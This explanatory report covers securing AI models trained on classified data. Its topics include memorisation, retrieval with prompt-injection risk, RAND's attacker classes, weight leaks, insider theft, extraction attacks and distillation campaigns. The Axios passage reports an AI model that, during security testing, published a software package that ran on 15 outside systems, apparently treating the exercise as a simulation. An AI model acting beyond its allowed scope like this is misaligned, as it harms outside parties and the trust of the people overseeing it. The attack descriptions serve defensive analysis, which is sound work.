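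### Filtering, deduplication and unlearning

Filtering removes sensitive items before training. A model can't memorise text it wasn't trained on, but filters miss some sensitive items. Google filtered some personal information and other sensitive data out of the Gemma training sets, and the ordinary Gemma models still memorised some of the text that remained. An agency could delete informants' names from its reports, but the remaining details might still identify the informants. Even if it removed every classified paragraph, the rest could still be classified as a compilation.

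Removing repeated copies from the training data (deduplication) should help, because repetition drives memorisation. But a program that looks for identical documents will miss the summary of a report, the update a week later and the briefing that quotes both. Removing those as well would deprive the model of real information.

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain items. The sure way is to retrain it without them, which can be very expensive. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights, but the agency then has to show that they erased the item and didn't just make the model less likely to output it. Instruction training is not an unlearning method, but it made memorised books almost disappear from Llama's answers, and a little fine-tuning brought many of them back. An unlearning method would have to withstand the same fine-tuning,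 and a thief with decades to work on the model could also try attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

### Leaving the documents outside the model

The main alternative to training on classified documents is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the agency keeps the documents in a separate store. When an analyst asks a question, a search program finds relevant documents that the analyst is allowed to read and adds them to the prompt. A thief who steals only the model gets none of the documents. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* reports Brian Raymond's view that this keeps strict access controls in place. His company, Unstructured, sells such technology.

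The access check has to happen outside the model. Microsoft's *Implement AI data security* advises that an AI system should have access only to data its user may see, and should never make the access decision itself. Otherwise, a clever prompt might get the model to reveal a document that the user has no right to read.

Retrieval leaves several weak points:

- The document store is still there to steal, and it holds the full text.
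- Prompts, answers and logs contain pieces of the retrieved documents.
- An analyst with access to many harmless documents can ask for a summary that adds up to a secret.
- A planted document can contain hidden instructions for the model, an attack known as prompt injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, or NCSC, has warned that no failsafe measure removes this risk.

Access checks limit what a planted instruction can reach, but it could still make the model copy secrets from an analyst's files into a document that more people can read.

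Retrieval is better than training for most office work, but it can't replace training on data such as sonar recordings, which wouldn't be useful if pasted into a prompt.

### Does a model inherit the classification of its data?

No public US rule appears to specify directly what classification a model takes after training on classified data. The closest official text is a notice of 30 March 2026 from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). It confirms that Executive Order 13526 and its implementing regulation apply to AI systems, and it bars staff from entering classified information into systems connected to unaccredited networks. It also describes AI systems that change their internal parameters in response to new information, but it doesn't specify how training on classified data affects a model's classification.

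Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of US National Security Agency advice on AI data security, reports a recommendation to classify a system's inputs and outputs at the same level. Applying this to model weights, as an output of training, would stretch guidance written mainly for organisations that use AI. Everforth ECS's *Securing Sensitive AI* states without qualification that models inherit the classification of their data, but this is a defence contractor's opinion, not a rule.

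A document inherits the highest classification level and the longest secrecy period among its sources. *What You Need to Know About Derivative Classification* (ClearanceJobs, 2020) gives the example of a summary that takes only a few sentences from a top secret document, which makes the whole summary top secret until security officials decide otherwise.

The evidence supports the same default for models, even though a thief would probably fail to recover most individual reports. A security officer who wants a lower classification has to show that the secrets can't be recovered, and extraction tests can't show that. As Cooper and colleagues stress, a failed attempt means only that one method didn't work. The case for an exception is strongest when the agency removed the secret details before training, or when each secret appeared only once and differential privacy limited its influence.

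Under the default, staff would have to treat everything written by a model trained on the archive as top secret, even a routine travel memo, until an authorized person reviews it, because the model can't reliably identify which reports shaped an answer. With retrieval, a program can label each answer according to the documents that went into the prompt.

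## How do analysts judge whether a state could steal a model?

A security officer can learn from a model's classification how carefully to handle it, but not whether the precautions would stop a foreign intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, gives the fullest public method for judging that. It studies how to protect the weights of leading commercial models, so its findings need adjusting before anyone applies them to a state system. However, it also considers a separate organisation running the model on its own premises, which is close to running a commercial model on a classified network.

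### From interviews to security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies and six were government specialists in information security. The rest came from the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats.

RAND first sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, or OC, by the people, time and money behind them. Based on RAND's scores for 38 attack methods, the last column of this table shows how many give each class more than a 20% chance of success.

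| Class | Typical attack | People | Time | Budget, up to | Methods above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | 10 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers taking easy opportunities | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | 15 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, or insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | 29 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | 37 |
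| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | 38 |

Insiders have far less money and skill than a crime syndicate, but RAND put both in the same class because defending against either costs about the same. State attackers have advantages that money can't buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. An OC5 operation can use access that a state has built up over decades.

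The 38 methods, which RAND calls attack vectors, fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing passwords and other credentials, undermining access controls, and bypassing them. The others are attacks specific to AI, access to isolated networks or private communications, physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence such as bribery. RAND included a vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The last rule was sensible because intelligence agencies hide their best methods, but outsiders can't check the vectors included under it.

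The experts then scored each class's chance of success with each vector from 1 to 5, and revised the scores over several rounds and in workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, so a single score may rest on the opinions of a few people. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of single numbers, so RAND set each score using its own judgment of the overall opinion, and it rejected opinions that known cases contradicted.

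RAND used the scores to design five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the attacker class of the same number. A defence against a vector belongs in the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 for it. For example, discovering and using a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about, scores 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2, so defences against it start at SL2. An armed break-in scores 1 for every class up to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so defences against it start at SL4.

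RAND then adjusted the levels in further consultations, partly so that a system would still have some protection if one layer failed. It offers the results as benchmarks, not as a pass-or-fail standard.

### What a score means

The scores are rough probabilities. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. Each score covers one operation against one target and takes into account whether the attacker would be willing to try. The scores come from expert judgement, and there is no public record of attempts and successes to check them against.

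In this scheme, an attack counts as successful if it merely brings the thief closer to the weights. If a theft takes three independent steps and each has a 70% chance of working, the chance that all three work is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. An OC5 score of 5 therefore does not mean that a top state has more than an 80% chance of getting the model.

RAND also assumes the victim is an average technology company with only widely available security, roughly SL1. On that assumption, 20 of the 38 vectors score 5 for OC5. Many of those scores would probably be lower for a classified network with vetted staff, guarded buildings and no connection to the internet.

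The exception is a vector that consists of defeating a particular defence. RAND assumes that the target has that defence, which makes these scores more useful for judging a state system. For example, an average company has no air gap, so RAND must have assumed one when scoring attempts to reach an air-gapped network. The score is 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, which means the experts thought an ordinary state operation would usually fail to cross an air gap, while a top-priority one would usually succeed.

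Some of RAND's AI-specific scores probably overstate the risk to a classified system, because RAND had in mind commercial models that usually need to be available online. In model extraction, for example, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct its weights. On a classified network, the attacker would first have to become, recruit or impersonate a cleared user.

### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

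The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, OC1 to OC3. They also agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Most agreed that nobody could be confident about the scores for AI-specific attacks.

They disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, and about physical intrusion, supply chains, human intelligence and access to isolated networks. They were especially divided over side channels and direct access to zero-days at scale. A side channel leaks information through a physical by-product of computing, such as radio emissions. Direct access to zero-days at scale means having a stock of unknown flaws ready to use, instead of finding one for a particular attack.

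This makes classified systems harder to assess, because the experts disagreed about the threats that matter most there. An air gap blocks much of the ordinary hacking on which they agreed, but the owner still has to worry about spies, suppliers and physical access.

RAND's text counts eight vectors that are probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5, but its table of scores shows nine:

| Attack vector | Chance for OC4 | Chance for OC5 |
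|---|---|---|
| Placing a spy in a job at the organisation | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Using leverage over the organisation | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Evading physical access controls | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Armed break-in | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Side channels | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Penetrating physically protected hardware | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Model extraction | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Deliberate backdoors in access-control systems | 20–40% | 20–40% |
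| Military takeover | Up to 20% | 20–40% |

The figure for armed break-ins is hard to take literally. It is supposed to account for the attacker's willingness to try, and few governments would send gunmen into a rival's data center to copy a file. Soldiers may also guard a military site, whereas the average company in RAND's estimates has no such protection.

In a follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the same attacker classes to algorithmic insights. They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors. The experts rated routes that rely on people, including careless talk by employees, as highly feasible for every class from OC1 to OC5. This makes sense because an engineer can memorize an idea but not a file of weights.

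The scores in the two studies aren't comparable. In the second, each expert answered yes or no to whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score there means that many experts thought the attack feasible, not that the attack is likely to work.

### Repeated attempts and long secrecy periods

RAND scored single operations, but a state that fails can try again. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

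1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Under RAND's rule, an attack vector with a 10% chance of success scores 1, so the corresponding security level would not have to include a defence against it. RAND acknowledges that many attempts raise the overall risk. It estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a state could easily try a valuable target several times.

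The same formula gives the risk over a long secrecy period, with p as the chance of theft in one year. If p is 2%, the risk is 2% for an office assistant that has to stay secret for one year, about 40% for an imagery model that has to stay secret for 25 years, and about 60% for a submarine-sound classifier that has to stay secret for 45 years. To keep the 45-year risk below 10%, the classifier's owner would have to hold the yearly chance to about 1 in 430. No expert panel could confidently tell that chance apart from 1 in 50, and both fall in the lowest band of RAND's scale.

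Real attempts aren't fully independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a flaw that makes a certain attack work every time, and that without the flaw the attack always fails. Ten attempts then have the same 10% chance of success as one. But attackers learn from failure, and over 45 years staff, equipment and software change, which gives a patient state new chances. The 60% figure is better read as a warning about how small yearly risks accumulate than as a forecast.

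### The attacker in the draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies and government specialists, is turning RAND's top security level into detailed requirements. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion and have skills years ahead of public knowledge. This description is almost the same as RAND's OC5.

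The draft's main case is an AI company close to automating its own research. A rival state might well spend $1 billion to get that company's model. It would hardly spend as much on an agency's copy of a commercial chatbot used for summaries, especially if it could take the same weights from the company. A model trained on decades of sonar recordings is a more plausible target for OC5, because no company holds a copy. An agency therefore needs to ask what its model is worth to an enemy before it decides to plan for this attacker.

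Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in incoming data, or whether encryption can secure long-distance links against a state. Governments already have clearance systems, so the vetting question is less pressing for a classified network, but the other two apply fully. Their draft also aims to prevent sabotage and loss of service, while RAND's scores cover only the theft of weights.

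### Security levels and government accreditation

RAND starts by considering the attacker, whereas governments usually start by considering the information they need to protect. Under CNSSI 1253, the rule for categorising US national security systems, an agency rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause as low, moderate or high. The ratings determine a starting set of controls from NIST SP 800-53, the government's catalogue of security measures. Assessors check the controls, and a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk and let the system operate.

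Accreditation has the advantages that an official answers for the decision, assessors examine a real system, and other agencies understand the result. But it doesn't directly establish whether a network could protect a company's model weights from 100 professional spies working for a year. RAND's security levels are meant for judging this, though RAND warns that experts disagree about which real systems meet them.

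Analysts can combine the two approaches. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as additions to NIST SP 800-53 and based its building requirements on the rules for SCIFs, but they have not yet mapped IL6's requirements onto SL5. Until somebody does, calling an IL6 network "SL4" or "SL5" is a guess. Such a network may well exceed SL5 in staff vetting but fall short in protections designed for AI chips, which ordinary classified systems never needed.

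The government is also starting to analyse threats to AI facilities in particular. In the summer of 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes the catalogue, released a draft analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centers. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as a response to the Trump administration's call for new technical standards for high-security sites.

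### How AI changes the 2024 scores

RAND marked seven attack vectors whose nature could change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. It didn't mark finding zero-days. That now looks like an omission, because AI models have become good at finding flaws in software.

AI can raise both p and n in the formula for repeated attempts. Aguirre, Brass Gershovich and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyber risk that divide an attack into steps. They estimate how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm, and tie these estimates to AI systems' benchmark results. Analysts can update such a model when a stronger AI system comes out, while RAND's table records opinions from 2024. The inputs are still estimates, so the extra detail doesn't guarantee more accurate answers. RAND's *Investigating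 the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study of how much AI helps human attackers, advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

Incidents in 2026 suggest that attacks which once took a skilled team now take much less human effort. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during security tests. In one case, a model published a software package that ran on 15 outside systems, apparently treating the exercise as a simulation. RAND had given an amateur at most a 20% chance of a successful attack through the software supply chain. The incidents don't disprove that estimate, since none was an attempt to steal weights, but the experts would probably give a higher number today.

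RAND defines its attacker classes partly by skilled labour, and AI can supply some of that labour. A few people with a strong model may now be able to do hacking that used to take ten professionals, so RAND's 2024 scores for weaker attackers are probably too low for companies connected to the internet. AI helps less against an air-gapped network, at least until an attacker gets inside. Small groups also still lack a state's legal cover, its wiretaps and its ability to place a spy in a company. Most of the nine vectors that RAND reserves for states need people or equipment near the target, or power over the organisation that owns it.

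### The Mythos exercise

Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. Two claims about Mythos concern what happens after an attacker gets inside. They differ in an important way, though people often treat them as one.

Senator Mark Warner made the stronger claim at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026. He said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and named General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, as his source.

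The weaker claim came on 23 June from an unnamed US official who spoke to the Associated Press. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly sensitive government systems, and that it found some vulnerabilities within hours. The official said this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

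Finding a vulnerability is different from using it to break in, so the two accounts conflict unless Warner was using "broke into" loosely. The official's version is safer to rely on because Warner was repeating what someone else had told him, and the official specifically ruled out a break-in. An anonymous source is still weak evidence, however, and the institutions involved have confirmed neither version. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press, and the White House and the Defense Department did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026).

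Neither account explains what access the model had at the start. If the testers gave it an account on the network or the source code, it skipped the hardest part of a foreign spy's job. Neither account claims that the model copied any AI weights, either. The exercise is better evidence that an AI model might find the next weakness in hours once hostile software or a disloyal employee is inside.

That would undermine a common reason for trusting isolated networks, which is that outsiders don't know the systems well enough to move around in them. It also suggests that RAND's score of 2 for OC3 on access to zero-days at scale is out of date. A government can't fix this by restricting Mythos alone. In a letter quoted by the Associated Press, more than 100 security experts and executives called Mythos models "not uniquely good at these tasks", and many said they regularly used other models, including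 open-source ones, for security audits. They were asking the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models, so they had a reason to play down the danger, but their use of other models is still relevant evidence.

Defenders can use the same tools. The test was part of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws before attackers exploit them. Whichever side acts first has the advantage, and on an air-gapped network somebody has to bring in every patch and install it without interrupting classified work.

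### Can any system withstand a determined state?

It is reasonable to argue that no system can reliably keep out the most capable states. RAND lists severe breaches at several US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even supporters of SL5, RAND's highest security level, make limited claims. Thiergart and colleagues write that it could "plausibly" thwart top-level state attacks. A proposal published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, offers protection from the overwhelming majority of attackers and treats further protection as optional.

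But the list of famous breaches doesn't show how often states fail, because agencies and spies rarely publicize failed or abandoned attempts. The list does show that money and secrecy don't guarantee safety, but not that every well-defended system will eventually be breached.

The absolute version of the argument also leaves out how few top-level operations a state can run. RAND thinks that even the most capable states run only a handful of OC5 operations, compared with more than 100 a year at OC4. If a defence stops everything below OC5, a state has to choose this model over nearly all its other targets. Even a state that could beat the defence may decide instead to steal a different copy, train its own model or recruit an official who knows the same secrets, in which case the defence has worked.

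How much a delay helps depends on how long the model must stay secret. If an agency holds off a top-priority theft operation for a year, it protects a commercial model for about as long as the model's abilities are worth stealing. But if a stolen classifier could expose submarines for 45 years, the same delay still leaves an enemy 44 years to use it.

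## How have models been stolen, leaked or copied so far?

Publicly known cases include leaked model weights, stolen designs for AI data centers, and attempts to copy a model's abilities by asking it millions of questions. No state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. The leaked weights all came from commercial models, and the worst losses from secret agencies were hacking tools, cipher keys and personnel files, so both kinds of case apply only imperfectly to a model on a classified network.

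### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files kept circulating. The leaker probably didn't have to hack anything, because Meta was already sending the weights to many outsiders and relying on their promise not to share them.

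Mistral, a French developer, lost a model through a customer. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-weight model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a company with early access. The copy was compressed to use fewer bits for each weight. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that may have helped Mistral identify the copy but didn't stop anyone from downloading it.

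An agency that runs a commercial model on its own machines holds a copy that could leak, as happened with Mistral's customer. But the agency's staff hold clearances and could go to prison for a leak, so a casual upload is far less likely.

At least one theft of weights involved a break-in. In October 2022 intruders got into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells story-writing and image-generating software, and the weights of its image model soon appeared online. NovelAI was an easier target than a frontier laboratory, let alone a military network.

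All three losses became known because somebody published the files, which a foreign intelligence service would have no reason to do.

### The Google engineer

The best-documented insider case in AI involves Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time, he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founding another, Zhisuan. The trade secrets covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department doesn't mention model weights in its account.

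In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, but the trade-secret convictions stood. Chhabria wrote in his order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, that the evidence couldn't prove that Ding "knew or intended" during the copying that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Ding was sentenced on 1 September to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release.

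The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal, and on 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The State Department says that the start-up programme MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

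The case is therefore one of proven theft by an insider and unproven help to a state, and people who cite it as Chinese espionage go further than the court did. Who was going to benefit hardly matters as evidence about security, because one employee with ordinary access copied Google's designs for nearly a year. The judge seems to have been unsure how capable the thief was. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", while at sentencing the judge called it "systematic" and "brazen". If the first description is closer to the truth, the case is more worrying, because a careful spy would have done better.

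Ding took algorithmic insights, broadly defined. A government laboratory that trains its own models has the same kind of documents, and many more people need to read them than need access to the weights.

### Breaches of technology companies and secret agencies

States have repeatedly broken into the companies that now supply classified AI. In 2010 Google disclosed an attack from China that had stolen some of its intellectual property. In 2023 a Chinese group obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret number that the company's servers accepted as proof of identity, and used it to read the email of senior US officials. In 2024 a federal review board reported that Microsoft still didn't know how the group had got the key. A Russian intelligence service also read the email of Microsoft executives and got into some of the company's source code.

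Hackers have breached telecommunications firms and the US Treasury as well as software makers. Salt Typhoon, a group that the US government says is sponsored by the Chinese state, compromised at least nine US telecommunications firms and collected audio and data from senior politicians, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Sanctions Chinese Entities for Telecoms, Treasury Hacks* (2025). The Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* announced penalties against a hacker it linked to the breach of the department's own systems. But these networks were connected to the outside world, and the Treasury described the files it lost as unclassified.

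Agencies with far stricter rules have also lost their best-kept secrets:

- From 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that belonged to the National Security Agency. Others built one of the tools into WannaCry, a piece of malicious software that disabled computers around the world in May 2017. The public still doesn't know how the group got them.
- In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's hacking tools. A court later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of taking them.
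- In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management found that intruders, whom US officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. The files described the debts, relatives and foreign contacts of people with clearances, which is useful to anyone choosing whom to recruit.
- John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold cipher keys to the Soviet Union for about 17 years before the FBI arrested him in 1985.

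The CIA case is the closest to a theft of weights. The tools Schulte stole were on an isolated internal network, and the agency's investigators estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. At two bytes per weight, 180 gigabytes is enough to store a model with 90 billion weights. The investigators found that the CIA didn't monitor what users did on the network, and learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. They wrote that the agency might still not know if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet.

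Vetted people have sold software secrets more recently. In October 2025 Peter Williams, the former general manager of Trenchant, pleaded guilty to selling eight of its components to a Russian broker. Trenchant is part of the defence contractor L3Harris and makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. On 24 February 2026 the State Department sanctioned a Russian dealer in such tools, Sergey Zelenyuk, and two companies over trade secrets stolen from a US company, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The US company appears to be Trenchant.

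Like model weights, hacking tools work for anyone who has a copy. But a stolen tool stops working against updated machines once a vendor fixes the flaw it exploits, while a stolen model doesn't depend on a flaw that a vendor can fix.

### Why no state theft of frontier weights is on record

As of late October 2026, no government or AI company appears to have confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights. The nearest public incident was a breach at OpenAI. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and the company thought the person had no tie to a foreign government. OpenAI told its employees about the breach but not the public or the FBI.

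That silence of more than a year is one reason the clean record proves little. A company that loses its weights has reason to keep quiet, to avoid alarming investors and customers. A government that discovers such a theft may hide it to protect the source who revealed it. The thief also has reason to keep the theft secret, since it gains most if the victim keeps using the same defences. Owners may not notice at all, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

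A small calculation shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose somebody puts the chance that a state has already stolen frontier weights at 30%, and thinks such a theft would have had a 10% chance of becoming public by now. Having seen no report, that person should lower the estimate to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 28%

RAND's experts indicated that most top-level state attacks don't become known, so the absence of a report is weak evidence that no theft has occurred.

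A little evidence, however, suggests that the Chinese laboratories accused of copying Claude lacked the weights of the models they queried. If they had the weights, they could run Claude privately and would not need to send it millions of questions through fake accounts. This is weaker evidence about intelligence services, which may steal things they don't share with companies.

### Reconstructing parameters from answers

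Someone who can only send questions to a model can still learn something about its weights. The last step of a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers, x, by a matrix W. This produces one score for each token in the vocabulary:

z = Wx

A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h, the width of the model, is usually a few thousand. Each list has one score per token, but all the lists a model can produce lie in a space with only h dimensions. Somebody who collects enough lists can find h by counting how many are linearly independent. The same lists reveal W, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

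In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final matrix of two small commercial OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models then behind ChatGPT, and estimated that recovering its final matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. In the same month as the paper, Matthew Finlayson and colleagues independently used a similar method to estimate the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096.

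These prices are now of historical interest, and the attack never recovered anything beyond the final layer. In Llama 3.1 70B, the open-weight model used in the book experiments, that layer has 8,192 × 128,256 weights, or about 1.05 billion. This is 1.5% of the model, which is not enough to run it. No later public work seems to have recovered a whole large language model from its answers.

Small classifiers are more exposed than language models. In late 2024 Carlini, the cryptographer Adi Shamir and colleagues recovered nearly a million parameters of an image classifier from its final labels alone, by working out exactly where the model switched from one label to another. The classifier was simple and handled only tiny pictures, and they could feed it any input they liked. A navy's sound classifier is probably larger and of a different design, but it has more in common with that network than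 a chatbot does, so the failure to extract language models is weak evidence that the navy's model is safe.

### What distillation copies

Distillation ignores the original's parameters and copies its behaviour. The copier sends prompts x to the stronger model, collects its answers y, and trains another model to make those answers likely by reducing

−Σ log q(y | x)

where q is the probability that the new model gives to each answer. This is ordinary language-model training, with the stronger model's answers in place of human writing. AI companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

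Training on a fairly small number of good answers from a stronger model can greatly improve a smaller one. DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025, used about 800,000 samples, most of them R1's worked solutions, to train smaller open models. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's solutions, solved 47%.

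The copier still needs a decent model to start from and the chips to train it, and gets the original's abilities only in areas that the prompts cover. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers imitated its style well enough to impress human judges, but barely improved on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. The US government wants to stop the practice but accepts that it has limits. Asia Times quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as writing that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

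A copy also lacks the original's safeguards unless the copier trains them in. If a model is kept secret because its knowledge is dangerous, a copy with 80% of the ability and no refusals could be nearly as harmful as the original.

### The 2026 campaigns

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June, Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee accusing Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date". The letter is quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The table shows the total for Alibaba alongside the February figures for each laboratory, which come from SiliconANGLE (2026).

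| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Date of accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | June 2026 |

Anthropic says that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, mainly to extract Claude's skills in programming and in long tasks done with little supervision. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so a company has to detect such a campaign from what the accounts have in common.

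Alibaba had no comment, Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets, in response to the sanctions in the Ding case, according to the Associated Press.

The White House had sided with the companies before the Alibaba letter. On 23 April its Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memo, NSTM-4, signed by Kratsios. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the memo's description of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. The office promised to share information about the campaigns with US developers, work with them on defences, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. Defense One (2026) points out that the memo names no companies.

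Large campaigns very likely took place, but how much they helped the copiers is still a guess. Anthropic can see its own accounts and traffic, so its count of suspicious exchanges is probably about right. Linking the accounts to a particular laboratory is harder, and nobody outside the company has been able to check how Anthropic did it. Anthropic also had something to gain, since the letter asks Congress for penalties on the laboratories and tighter controls on chip exports. OpenAI has made similar complaints about DeepSeek, and the memo says that the government has information of its own, but neither supplies evidence that the public can examine. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the debate has relied on disclosures by the targeted companies and that the record doesn't show how much any laboratory depends on distillation.

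### Copying through queries on a classified network

Fake accounts make distillation practical on the internet, but strangers can't open accounts on a classified network. A spy with a clearance who asked 200 questions every working day would send about 50,000 a year. At that rate, collecting the 28.8 million answers in the alleged Alibaba campaign would take 576 years. The spy would also have to get the answers out of the building. At roughly 4 kilobytes each, they would total 115 gigabytes, so trying to steal a model file would make as much sense.

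A foreign state would also have little reason to distill an unmodified commercial model on a classified network, because it can question the public version from abroad. The abilities worth copying there are those the government has added. The number of queries needed protects these less, because a narrow model can be copied with far fewer answers, and each answer may be a single label. If an enemy navy had its own recordings of unidentified submarines, a few thousand labels from the sound classifier would help it train its own, and a spy might be able to write that many down. But the spy would first have to get the recordings onto the network and run them through the classifier without arousing suspicion, which is a much bigger obstacle than the number of queries.

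Automated use also makes large numbers of queries harder to notice. If analysts' software calls the model all day to sort incoming reports, another 50,000 calls may not stand out, and a hijacked program could make them without anyone typing them.

Logging helps only if somebody reads the logs, as the CIA learned the hard way. Anthropic watches for distillation on the public internet but says it can't do so on classified networks. An agency that uses its models there has to look for the same patterns itself, with less experience in recognizing them.

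## What does an adversary gain by capturing a machine with a model inside?

Guards and fences protect a model in a data center, but a model in a drone, missile or armoured vehicle has to travel towards the enemy, who may capture some of those machines intact. A portable computer at a field headquarters or on an aircraft faces a similar risk, but its users may have time to destroy it.

The captor can gain a working copy of the model, clues to its training data and sensors, and the means to design objects that fool every other machine with the same weights. The ability to fool other machines is probably the most harmful, because losing one machine then makes the whole fleet vulnerable.

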